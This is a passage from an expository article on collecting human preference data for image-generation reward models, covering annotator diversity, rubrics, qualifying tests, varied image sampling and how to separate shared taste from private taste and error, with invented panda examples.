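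Wu and colleagues split their budget between the two aims. They had many annotators rank the same images only in the test set, partly to record how much people differ. The test set has only 400 groups of images, but ten annotators ranked the nine or ten images in each group, which produced 153,000 comparisons, about 19% of the whole dataset.

Extra votes are least useful when people like two images almost equally. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed Pick-a-Pic by comparing votes for two models on the same prompt, and classed 14.2% of these comparisons as near-ties, with a median margin of 0.045. If that margin means a win rate of 54.5%, a developer would need about 970 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If it means a 4.5-point gap between the two models' shares, the developer would need about 3,900. Collecting that many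 votes to detect such a slight preference is rarely worthwhile, so it makes more sense to record the pair as nearly even.

Collecting more strangers' votes on one pair also won't show whether people are nearly indifferent or split into two groups with firm preferences. To find out, a developer would have to check whether the people who chose the flasks also chose the clearer, brighter picture in other pairs, which requires many judgements from each person. This kind of analysis is possible with PAMELA, whose annotators rated an average of 365 images each, but not with a dataset of single votes from a million people.

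### DIVE: a test of whether the mix matters

The PRISM project (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gathered individual people's feedback on language models to study how judgements vary between people and cultures. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, examines the same question for images. Its dataset, DIVE, concerns harm rather than taste, but it directly tests what happens when the mix of annotators changes.

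Rastogi and colleagues started with Adversarial Nibbler, a public collection of images that people had generated with innocent-looking prompts and submitted as unsafe. Five "policy raters", trained in safety guidelines, had already checked each image. The researchers chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs, favouring images on which the submitter and the policy raters disagreed. They chose 450 pairs for possible bias, such as an image generated from the prompt "a group of typical scientists", 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence.

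They then recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. After they removed careless annotators, 637 remained. Each person judged about 50 images, and every image received about 32 judgements. Annotators rated on five-point scales how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

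Agreement was low, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.24, partly because of how the images were chosen. The submitter and all five policy raters had agreed that 44% of the images in the original collection were unsafe, compared with 5.5% of the images Rastogi and colleagues selected. A random sample of generated images would probably have produced more agreement.

Average scores differed modestly between groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators gave an average of 1.20 for harm to themselves and White annotators 0.77, while women gave 1.08 and men 0.85. The three age bands were almost identical, at 0.96 or 0.97. A Black annotator had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White annotator, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women against men and 50.3% for the youngest band against the oldest.

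All these gaps narrowed, to 53%, 52% and 50.2%, when annotators judged harm to others. Asking people to predict how others will react seems to hide some of the differences between annotators. A developer who wants the views of a varied pool should therefore ask annotators for their own views.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether members of a group share a view by dividing the reliability within the group by the reliability between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Black annotators aged 18 to 27 had the highest ratio, 1.38, with a reliability of 0.33 within the group and 0.24 with outsiders. Black annotators aged 28 to 43 came next with 1.29, and Black annotators as a whole scored 1.12. Of the 41 groups and combinations tested, only these three had results that remained statistically significant after correcting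 for multiple comparisons.

Combining ethnicity with age or gender often revealed more cohesion than either did alone, but not always. Latino and East Asian annotators aged 44 and over both scored 0.83, so each group agreed with outsiders slightly more than with its own members. Even among young Black annotators, the most cohesive group, reliability was 0.33, so members still disagreed about many images and one annotator would represent the rest poorly.

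Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small panels that companies often use. For each image, they drew five responses from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then checked whether each panel's average exceeded a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the panels disagreed in the same direction in at least half the draws. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the comparison panels did not, while White panels did not flag 17 that non-White panels did. In each category of harm, panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 images that panels of men did not.

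Changing the panel would alter the verdict on roughly one bias image in twenty, which is a large number for a company that screens millions of images. The results for ethnic groups are less certain than the repeated draws make them look. Each image had only about six judgements from each ethnic group, so drawing five of them a hundred times mostly picks the same people again. The simulation covers only these annotators, and a new group might flag a different set of images.

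Rastogi and colleagues also compared DIVE's annotators with the tools companies already have, namely the policy raters and two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three checks rated 307 of the 450 bias images (68%) as safe, compared with 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. An image counted as missed if a check passed it but the most common score among DIVE's annotators reached a chosen level of harm. Each check missed a high share of the bias images, while the policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent ones.

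Rastogi and colleagues favoured disputed cases when choosing images, and this selection exaggerates how often policy raters miss problems in general. The policy raters' majority had already called 76% of the selected images safe, compared with 47% of the original collection. The researchers also had no demographic information about the policy raters, who may have passed an image because they lacked some relevant experience or because they were correctly applying a written rule that DIVE's annotators had never seen. The findings still give developers good reason to add a varied pool of annotators when testing for bias, because the existing checks for bias agreed with each other but many members of the public disagreed with all of them.

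As a cheaper alternative to recruiting people, Rastogi and colleagues tried telling a small language model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. Its ratings correlated with those of the real people at only about 0.23, and showing it examples of human ratings did not help.

### Demographics as a stand-in for taste

One objection to recruiting by demographic group is that two women of the same age and ethnicity can like completely different pictures. DIVE's results support this, since reliability within groups was barely higher than overall. The study also had to use broad categories. Its "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East, and its "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians. Everyone lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least some technical or community college education, so the pool left out most of the world's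 population even though it filled all 30 demographic groups.

Demographics appear to matter even less for taste. Maerten and colleagues trained a model to predict individual people's ratings, then removed one kind of information at a time. Without demographic details, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.498 to 0.490 for new people, and it rose from 0.556 to 0.573 for people already in the training data. Removing the label that identified each individual lowered the correlation for this second group from 0.556 to 0.508. A person's past ratings were therefore more informative than their age or gender. Demographics may still predict some specific preferences, since the same model produced more saturated images when it optimised for younger people. However, Maerten and colleagues did not test this prediction by asking each age group to compare the images.

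The objection is weaker for safety. If an image mocks a particular group, its members are more likely to recognise the insult, and a pool without them may all rate the image safe. A quota makes a panel less likely to miss the insult, though the two or three group members on it may not speak for the rest. Rastogi and colleagues treat demographics as a rough substitute for lived experience, and suggest that later studies also use people's values or self-descriptions.

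A developer who cares about taste could measure applicants' tastes before recruiting the full pool. Each applicant would choose between the same few dozen pairs of images, varying in lighting, colour, detail and degree of realism. The developer would then group applicants with similar answers and hire from each group. The test could be short, since Maerten and colleagues' predictions for new people were most accurate with 15 rated images from each person, and adding more did not improve them. Sorting applicants this way would give a small pool a wider range of tastes than age and gender quotas could, provided the developer does not reject people whose choices look unusual.

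## Writing the task: instructions, options shown and quality checks

A developer can recruit people with many different tastes and still collect nearly uniform answers. The developer can instruct annotators on what to value, or use a qualifying test to reject anyone who answers unusually. Even annotators who pass the test and follow their own taste can't express it if all the images they see look alike.

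### Whose criteria annotators apply

Many developers give annotators a rubric, a written set of criteria for judging images. *PAL* argues that a strict rubric makes data uniform because it "essentially crowdsources the criteria of the rubric" and fails to draw out people's own preferences. Suppose the rubric for the panda pictures puts matching the prompt above beauty, and its examples treat missing equipment as a mismatch. If 100 annotators follow it, all of them will choose the panda with the flasks, including the 60 who prefer the moody one, so the vote will measure how well they followed the rubric.

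The 2024 version of *PAL* made this complaint about Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB together, but their instructions differ a great deal. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) quote all three in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. Pick-a-Pic told its users to "Click the image you personally prefer", which is hardly a rubric. Kirstain and colleagues presented this as an advantage over ImageReward. They thought ImageReward's makers had to define criteria because hired workers, unlike people making pictures for themselves, have no personal reason to care which image wins. A rubric therefore cannot explain why *PAL* counted few disagreements among Pick-a-Pic's users.

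The HPD instructions fall in between. They listed "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" and "image quality" as things to consider, but not how much each should count. Two annotators could therefore follow the same instructions and still choose different pandas, one for the lighting and the other for the flasks. Wu and colleagues tested annotators by having them rank 300 groups of images before they started work, but set no fixed standard for accepting their answers because preference is subjective.

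*PAL*'s objection fits ImageRewardDB best. Its instructions set "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness" as the criteria, and a long annotation document explained each one with examples. Annotators first rated every image on seven-point scales and ticked boxes for faults such as distorted bodies, then ranked the images. The document also gave rules for common conflicts between criteria. For example, a less toxic image should rank above a more toxic one that matches the prompt better. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that "a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets" but believed that objective criteria and social ethics could bring annotators to a consensus. They also listed departure from mainstream taste in style, along with faults such as extra limbs, among the problems their work should fix.

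Some evidence suggests that such criteria differ from what users want. Kirstain and colleagues tested existing reward models on Pick-a-Pic choices, where random guessing scores 56.8%. ImageReward scored 61.1%. The original Human Preference Score, trained on Discord users' own picks, scored 66.7% despite having much less training data. This comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions, because the two models also differ in design and in the prompts and images used to train them.

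Xu and colleagues reported a much better result for ImageReward, which ranked six image generators in the same order as they did. But they had followed the criteria they wrote for their annotators, so the match shows that ImageReward learned those criteria, not that people with other criteria would rank the generators the same way.

### An experiment with attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether the wording of an instruction changes people's choices. They recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept 47 after excluding those who withdrew consent or didn't finish the survey. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four images of faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", depending on the instruction they received.

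Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. These two contained no generation errors, so the researchers could compare them without such errors affecting the result. After each ranking, participants rated each face's attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity from 0 to 100. For every pair of real faces, the researchers subtracted the lower-ranked face's attractiveness rating from the higher-ranked face's, then averaged these differences for each participant.

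Under both instructions, participants gave higher ranks to faces they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). This tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). The p-values measure how surprising the results would be if there were no effect, not how large the effect is. The last result is the least secure because it comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

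Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face higher because they had just placed it first. The researchers also assumed that the photographs were about equally sharp and realistic. None were labelled "blurry" in the source collection, but this is a fairly crude check.

Even with these doubts, the study suggests that *PAL*'s argument is too strong. Participants who were supposed to judge fidelity still seem to have let attractiveness influence them, so answers reflect both the requested criteria and people's own tastes, and changing the wording of the instructions changes the balance between the two. The same answer also means different things under the two instructions. Ranking a beautiful face first is a good answer about aesthetic preference, but a poor one about fidelity if the other photograph is just as sharp.

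The study also shows that strict wording can protect a minority. Most people like attractive faces, so annotators tend to agree on them, and a developer who looks only for disagreement would miss this preference. An instruction that weakens it helps users who ask for ordinary faces. In a separate audit of reward models, Mannering and colleagues found that ImageReward was the least biased towards attractive faces of the five trained on human preferences. They suggest that rating each image before ranking may have made its annotators slow down and concentrate on quality. In their own study, people who took longer showed less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

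### Screening annotators by agreement

Developers need to exclude people who click at random, and many do so by checking how often an applicant agrees with a reference answer. This works when the reference answer is correct and the alternative is a mistake, but qualifying tests often also include questions of taste.

Xu and colleagues had applicants study the annotation document and take a test. They measured each applicant's agreement with the researchers and with the majority of annotators, and did not hire those who scored low. Yet the researchers agreed with each other only 71.2% of the time, so they were testing applicants against a standard they often disagreed on themselves. They also took the 466 prompts in ImageReward's test set from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than other annotators did. People with different tastes were therefore less likely to be hired and,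 if hired, less likely to influence the test of the finished model.

To set a standard for HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images, with what they call an 80% convergence rate. Each applicant judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists on at least 16. Someone guessing at random would pass 0.6% of the time. But if the convergence rate means that a typical artist matches the reference answer on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the test 37% of the time.

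To see who else fails, suppose 12 of the 20 pairs contain an obvious error, such as a panda with three arms, and the other eight are matters of taste. The table compares two careful applicants with one who clicks at random on half the pairs and answers the rest carefully.

| Applicant | Matches on the 12 error pairs | Matches on the 8 taste pairs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, common taste | 95% | 85% | 97% |
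| Random on half the pairs, common taste | 72.5% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Careful, minority taste | 95% | 25% | 7% |

The careful applicant with a minority taste is less likely to pass than the careless applicant, who ignores half the questions. If the developer counted only the 12 error pairs and required 10 correct answers, both careful applicants would pass 98% of the time and the careless one 32% of the time. A longer test would further separate the careful applicants from the careless one.

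Ma and colleagues then applied a second filter to the HPDv3 pairs these annotators judged. Between nine and 19 people judged each pair, and it was used to train HPSv3 only if its "inter-annotator confidence level" was above 95%. If this means the share of annotators who agree, only unanimous pairs qualify, since even 18 out of 19 is just 94.7%. Suppose 70% of people prefer the moody panda to the one with flasks. Nine annotators would agree unanimously only 4% of the time, and would then almost always choose the moody panda. If the figure is instead a statistical confidence level, eight votes out of nine might be enough, but that would still remove about 80% of such pairs. HPSv3 represents contested images with wider curves, so this filter removes many of the examples from which it could learn which images divide people. The training data also included images from the generator Midjourney,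 but Ma and colleagues took the preference labels for those directly from Discord rather than from the screened annotators.

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a spread of scores describes image preferences better than a single number. But they accept training data only from annotators whose audited accuracy exceeds a set threshold. These annotators score four qualities, including aesthetics, where "accuracy" can only mean agreement with whoever checks the answers. In the test set, which has several scores per image, they also drop the highest and lowest score before combining the rest. If five people rate an image 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, the only high score is dropped. Most training images have just one human score, so the spread the model learns reflects its own uncertainty about the score and is not a direct record of how people differ.

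In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) screened image pairs even more strictly when they added to existing preference data. Three experts rated each image out of ten, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three preferred the same image and the ratings were more than five points apart. These pairs help teach a model to recognise a clearly better image, but a model trained only on them would have no examples of two good images that appeal to different people.

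Developers can look for carelessness without checking anyone's taste. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues monitored activity on the site and banned people who judged images unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. These checks will miss someone who clicks slowly at random. Unlike an agreement test, they do not penalise a careful user for preferring murky pictures.

### Images too alike to reveal a taste

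Annotators can choose only from the images they are shown. Suppose a generator draws a panda with flasks in 5% of images and a panda in moody lighting without flasks in the rest. If the developer picks two images at random, the chance of getting one of each is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Out of 3,000 comparisons, about 285 would show which kind of panda the annotator prefers. The other 2,715 would mostly record smaller preferences between two similar pictures. Showing four images at a time would only raise the chance of including both kinds to about 19%.

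In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 leading language models. The people's preferences varied considerably more than the models' responses. As a result, standard ways of collecting comparisons did not give alignment methods enough information to learn how people's preferences differ, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary around the world. Recruiting more annotators would not solve this, because annotators can choose only from the responses that models have written.

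Their solution, which they call negatively correlated sampling, was to make the options deliberately different. When one response takes a position, the others become less likely to take it. They found that prompting a model to write varied responses was enough to make alignment methods significantly better at learning different preferences. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from annotators in as many countries. The experiments concern text, but the same arithmetic applies to the panda images. A developer who always paired a moody panda with one that had flasks would learn something about this taste from all 3,000 comparisons.

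For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) generated up to 20 images of public spaces for each prompt and used an algorithm to pick the four that differed most. They found that prompts written by people led to more distinctive images than those written by a language model, and that this affected how decisively annotators chose. Developers who want varied images therefore have reason to consider the prompts as well as the generator.

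Taking images from several generators does not solve the problem by itself, because some generators are worse than others. If one panda is well drawn and the other has a distorted face, nearly everyone will choose the first, whatever they think about the lighting. To learn about taste, a developer needs images of similar quality that differ in style.

### What a rubric adds

Defenders of rubrics usually say that rubrics make annotators more reliable. Without a shared definition of "good", one annotator may reward bright colours while another checks whether hands have the right number of fingers, so their votes measure different things. The published agreement figures don't show how much a rubric helps. ImageReward's annotators had a detailed rubric and agreed less often than HPD v2's, but the two groups judged different images.

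*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined agreement on more detailed ratings. Three annotators scored each image on five-point scales for qualities such as plausibility and match with the prompt. They gave identical scores in about 25% of cases, and their highest and lowest scores were at most one point apart in about 85%. The paper calls the 85% figure good agreement, but scores near the middle of a scale are often close together by chance. If the five scores had frequencies of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, three people drawing at random would give identical scores 8% of the time and stay within one point 41% of the time, both well below the annotators' rates.

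A stronger argument for rubrics is that other people can inspect the resulting judgements. A developer can see what to fix from a low score for anatomy, but not from a click on the other image. The tick-boxes in Xu and colleagues' task showed that body problems were by far the most common fault, averaging 21.14% across prompt categories, compared with 3.16% for objects that the generator had wrongly repeated.

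A rubric also lets critics see whose standards annotators applied. Jin and colleagues' annotation document pairs each score on each quality with 15 to 20 example images, or at least 300 in total. Annotators score a new image by finding the examples most like it. For physical plausibility, this gives everyone the same idea of a serious mistake. For aesthetics, the examples that earn a 5 define the preferred style, but anyone who can see them can at least object to the selection.

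### Criteria written with a community

A rubric can come from people other than researchers. Mushkani and colleagues spent two years working with 30 community organisations in Montreal on what makes a public space inclusive. In workshops, residents described their reactions to pictures of existing places, which produced 634 concepts. The group merged these into 35 criteria and then, after further discussion and ranking, into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

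The process let residents decide what counted, but it also simplified their views. The definition of safety includes both an active presence of people and protective barriers, and someone may feel safer with one but uneasy about the other. Two annotators judging safety can therefore prefer different streets.

Eighteen participants then compared pairs of images using a slider that ran from a strong preference for the left image to a strong preference for the right, with a neutral midpoint. In a trial, people found it hard to judge all six criteria at once, so the researchers showed three at random for each pair. This produced 35,510 annotations for training, each covering one to three criteria. The researchers reduced these to a single label per pair by majority vote, which removed much of the disagreement that the earlier work had preserved. They then trained Stable Diffusion XL on the resulting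 labels.

When participants compared the retrained generator with the original, about 700 judgements favoured the new version, 300 favoured the old one and 1,100, more than half, were neutral. The new version won 70% of the rest. Mushkani and colleagues see the large number of neutral judgements as a sign that current methods can't capture such varied preferences. It could also mean that the training changed the images too little for people to notice, or that a picture of a street doesn't contain enough information to judge how inclusive the street is. A forced choice, with no neutral option, would have hidden how often participants had no preference.

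### A new rubric for each prompt

Some prompts call for criteria that would make no sense for others. A medical diagram needs correct labels, but a dream scene does not even need gravity. RubricRM, the reward model that Kan and colleagues built, therefore writes a separate rubric for each prompt. The rubric lists several criteria, describes what each score from 0 to 4 means and gives every criterion a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The model then gives image k a score s_i for each criterion and calculates the total:

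S(k) = Σ w_i × s_i(k)

The table applies this formula to invented scores for the two pandas, using two sets of weights.

| Criterion | Panda A | Panda B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory equipment | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Mad scientist" character | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lighting | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Panda B wins by 3.1 to 2.8 with the first weights, and panda A wins by 3.4 to 2.7 with the second. Two people could agree on every score and still prefer different images because they care about different things. An ordinary reward model gives only the final number, but this format lets a reader see that the disagreement is about the weights.

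The version with nine billion parameters chose the same image as people in 72.00% of comparisons on the MMRB2 benchmark and 74.12% on GenAI-Bench. These results show that it predicts recorded preferences fairly well, but not that its rubric gives the real reasons for them. To create the training examples, Kan and colleagues told a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which image people had preferred and had it write a rubric and scores. They discarded any example whose scores favoured the other image. If an annotator had chosen panda B because it looked friendlier, Gemini might still have explained the choice by citing the flasks.

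RubricRM also adapts its weights to the prompt and not to the user, so two people who type the same prompt get the same weights. A developer could make the method more pluralistic by letting users change the weights or by estimating them from each user's earlier choices.

### The panda task, rewritten

A developer comparing panda pictures could combine the useful parts of these designs. The rewritten version below separates personal choice from errors and does not test people on their taste.

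| Part of the task | Version that hides disagreement | Version that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Two random outputs from one generator | Two images without obvious faults, picked from 20 to differ in lighting, colour, detail or realism |
| Main question | "Which image is better, considering beauty and match with the prompt?" | "Which image would you choose for yourself?" |
| Possible answers | A or B | A, B, "I like both equally" or "I like neither" |
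| Errors | Part of the main question | A separate question for each image: "Is anything missing or drawn wrongly?" |
| Qualifying test | Agreement with researchers on every pair | Correct answers on obvious errors, and consistent answers on repeated pairs |
| What the developer stores | The majority's choice | Every answer, with an anonymous label for each annotator |

The question about personal choice comes first because an annotator who has just looked for faults may then choose the most technically correct image, if Mannering and colleagues are right about ImageReward. Developers who only want to measure errors should reverse the order or leave out the personal question.

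For the consistency check, the developer shows ten pairs a second time, with the left and right images swapped, and requires the same choice on at least eight. Someone clicking at random would pass about 5% of the time, while a careful person who repeats 90% of their choices would pass 93% of the time, whichever panda they prefer. The repeated pairs should contain clearly different images, because even careful people change their minds when they like two pictures almost equally.

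Annotators will not always agree about errors either. The prompt specifies a mad scientist but not a laboratory, so some annotators will report panda A's lack of flasks as an error, while others will report no error.

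## Telling taste from error when annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree about panda A's missing flasks because the prompt is vague or because some of them didn't look for flasks. A 60 to 40 vote on which panda is better is just as hard to interpret. People may have clicked carelessly, liked the two images almost equally, understood the question differently, or had different tastes. A developer should replace careless annotators and rewrite an unclear question, but keep the differences in taste.

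*Diverging Preferences*, a study of preference data for language models, sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, report that annotators in this research disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were purely errors. The proportions may differ for images.

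The table shows four invented crowds that all vote 60 to 40 for the moody panda. Two people picked at random from the same crowd agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whichever crowd it is, so you can't tell the crowds apart by their agreement rate alone.

| Why the invented crowd splits | Two people agree | One person makes the same choice twice | People reject a three-armed panda | Two people agree after the question is clarified |
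|---|---|---|---|---|
| The images are almost equally good | 52% | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Everyone prefers the moody panda but clicks at random 80% of the time | 52% | 52% | 60% | 52% |
| People have firm but different tastes | 52% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| People share a taste but read the question in two ways | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In real crowds these causes occur together. The same checks still help, but they all require more than one judgement of the same images. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) had only one rater for each pair, so it measured agreement over all the ratings of each image model instead. Raters could agree that one model is usually better and still disagree about most of its individual images.

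### Asking the same person twice

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* had people rate the same faces twice. For judgements of gender in unfamiliar faces, a person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, and two different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. People were less consistent with themselves about dominance, but they also disagreed with each other much more than that inconsistency could explain.

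These two correlations give a rough estimate of how much of people's stable judgement they share. In a simple model, where ratings vary because of shared taste, private taste and error:

Same person twice = (shared + private) / (shared + private + error)

Two different people = shared / (shared + private + error)

Dividing the second correlation by the first leaves shared / (shared + private), which is about 91% for gender and 60% for dominance.

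Annotators may change their answers because their judgment has shifted, not because they were careless. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. The two rounds had a weighted kappa of 0.54, and most of the changes were one step on the scale. The paper attributes the changes to the annotator becoming more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people or things, not to ambiguous images. A shorter gap reduces this drift but makes it easier for people to remember their first answer.

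Consistent choices don't prove taste, because someone who never reads the prompt may choose the moody panda every time. Asking annotators separately about errors helps, because a person who notices that the flasks are missing and still chooses that panda has shown a preference.

### Comparing groups

If taste differs between groups, members should agree with each other more than with outsiders, as DIVE's young Black annotators did (0.33 within the group, 0.24 with outsiders). A developer can also group people by their choices instead of their demographics, but must test the groups on images that weren't used to form them. Suppose 100 people each flip a coin to choose between two images of pandas. Grouping them by their answers produces two groups with perfect agreement, but if they flip again for the next pair, members of the same group will agree only about half the time.

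Finding no difference between groups does not rule out differences in taste within them.

### Splitting the ratings into four parts

A more detailed test is possible when several people rate the same images twice. In this invented example, four annotators rate three images of pandas from 1 to 10 and rate them again a week later.

| Invented annotator | Panda A, moody | Panda B, with flasks | Panda C, with three arms |
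|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, then 10 | 6, then 5 | 4, then 5 |
| Ben | 8, then 7 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 2 |
| Cara | 5, then 6 | 10, then 9 | 5, then 4 |
| Dan | 4, then 3 | 7, then 8 | 2, then 3 |

The overall average is 5.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 5.5, splits into four parts:

- Image: pandas A and B average 6.5 and panda C averages 3.5. Their distances from 5.5 are 1, 1 and 2, and the average of the squares is 2.
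- Person: Ana and Cara average 6.5, while Ben and Dan average 4.5. Everyone is 1 point from the overall average, so this part is 1.
- Person-by-image: panda A is 1 point above average and Ana is 1 point more generous than average, which predicts a rating of 7.5. Ana actually gives it 9.5 on average, 2 points more. Ana and Ben both rate panda A 2 points higher than predicted and panda B 2 points lower, while Cara and Dan do the opposite. Nobody departs from the prediction for panda C, so this part is (4 + 4 + 0) / 3, or 2.67.
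- Error: every rating is half a point from that person's average for the image, so this part is 0.25.

The total is 5.92, of which 45% is person-by-image, 34% image, 17% person and 4% error. With only the first week's ratings, nobody could separate person-by-image from error, because Ana's 9 for panda A might have been either her taste or a slip.

The calculation treats these four people and three pandas as the whole population. Researchers who want to generalise from a sample use a statistical model that also corrects for chance differences.

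The image part contains whatever people agree on, including their dislike of the third arm. The person part is harder to interpret, because Ana may like pandas more than Ben does or may give higher scores in general. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

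The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this kind of analysis to define a "beholder index", the private share of taste. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) explains its two versions. If the person part reflects only how people use the scale, the index is person-by-image / (person-by-image + image), which is 0.57 for the invented pandas. If it reflects real differences in liking, it is added to both the numerator and denominator, and the index rises to 0.65.

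### Shared and private taste for faces, scenes and art

Hönekopp found that people shared only about half of their stable taste in faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that this share depended considerably on how varied the faces were. If a researcher shows only faces of similar attractiveness, people have little to agree about, and taste looks more private. The same would happen with images from one generator that are all about equally good.

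Leder and colleagues therefore chose images that differed widely in how much people had liked them in earlier tests. They had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks twice, one week apart. The table shows the results for the half who rated according to their own taste.

| Part of the variance | Faces | Abstract art |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 44.7% | 15.9% |
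| Person-by-image | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Person | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Session effects | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Error | 18.2% | 22.6% |

Private taste made up 36% of taste in faces and 74% in abstract art, by the version of the index that leaves out the person part. Carelessness can't explain this difference, since the error shares were similar. A person's ratings in the two weeks correlated at 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for art, whereas different people's ratings correlated at 0.48 to 0.58 for faces and only about 0.2 for art.

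Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that people's tastes were more alike for faces and natural landscapes than for paintings and architecture, although people were about equally consistent with themselves in all four. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) suggested that tastes in art and architecture may not converge because the features of artworks and buildings have no clear relevance to most people's lives.

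Another explanation is that people agree when images mean the same thing to them. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an earlier experiment in which Vessel and Rubin had people choose between pairs of images. Each person's choices were consistent, but people agreed with each other much more about real-world images than about abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin argued that real-world images bring similar associations to mind, while people find their own meanings in abstract ones.

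Upbringing may also affect taste. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found that environment alone, including the environment family members share, appeared to explain how typical a person's taste in abstract images was. If so, annotators with similar backgrounds may have less varied tastes than annotators with different backgrounds.

Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to predict what people in general would like. The private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces and from 74% to 68% for art. The average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 for faces but 0.64 for art, so participants seem to have had a much clearer idea of what other people find attractive in a face than of what they like in art. Asking annotators what most people would like may therefore work reasonably well for portraits but poorly for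 abstract images.

These findings suggest that a single agreement threshold would be biased against some kinds of images. Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 to ensure reliability when they had experts score individual images. A threshold like this probably keeps more portraits than abstract pictures, even if annotators judge both with equal care.

A reliable average does not show that people agree, either. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two people's beauty ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.40. But when the researchers split the participants into random halves, the two halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.976. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k people, whose ratings have a typical correlation of r, is

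k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.40, 61 people are enough to reach 0.976. Adding people makes the average more stable without making their tastes more alike.

### The missing disagreements in Pick-a-Pic

*PAL* reports surprisingly little disagreement in Pick-a-Pic. More than one user labelled each of 12,487 training pairs, and they disagreed on 701 of them (5.6%). It found no disagreements among 1,261 validation pairs and 1,453 test pairs. It attributes the lack of variety to rubrics.

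The 94.4% agreement in *PAL* is hard to reconcile with the 68.0% that friends and colleagues of Kirstain et al. scored when predicting users' choices. The 68.0% includes half points for ties, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the random score of 56.8% offers a way to convert them. Someone who always answered "tie" would score 56.8% if 13.6% of users' answers were ties. If that is where the figure comes from, the predictors matched about 71% of users' clear choices, assuming they never called a tie, or about 73%, assuming they called ties at random as often as users did. Both are far below 94.4%.

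Both figures could be correct if the repeated pairs were unusually easy. In HPD v2, agreement reached 93.1% when one generator was plainly better than the other. But easy pairs can't plausibly explain why the validation and test sets contain no disagreements. At the training set's rate, their 2,714 pairs should contain about 152 disagreements, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. Even if people disagreed on only one pair in 200, there would be about 14.

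It is also unclear how two users came to judge the same pair. Pick-a-Pic's users judged new images for their own prompts, and the app replaced the losing image each time, so even one user would not normally see a pair twice. The process was not designed to collect more than one judgment of the same pair.

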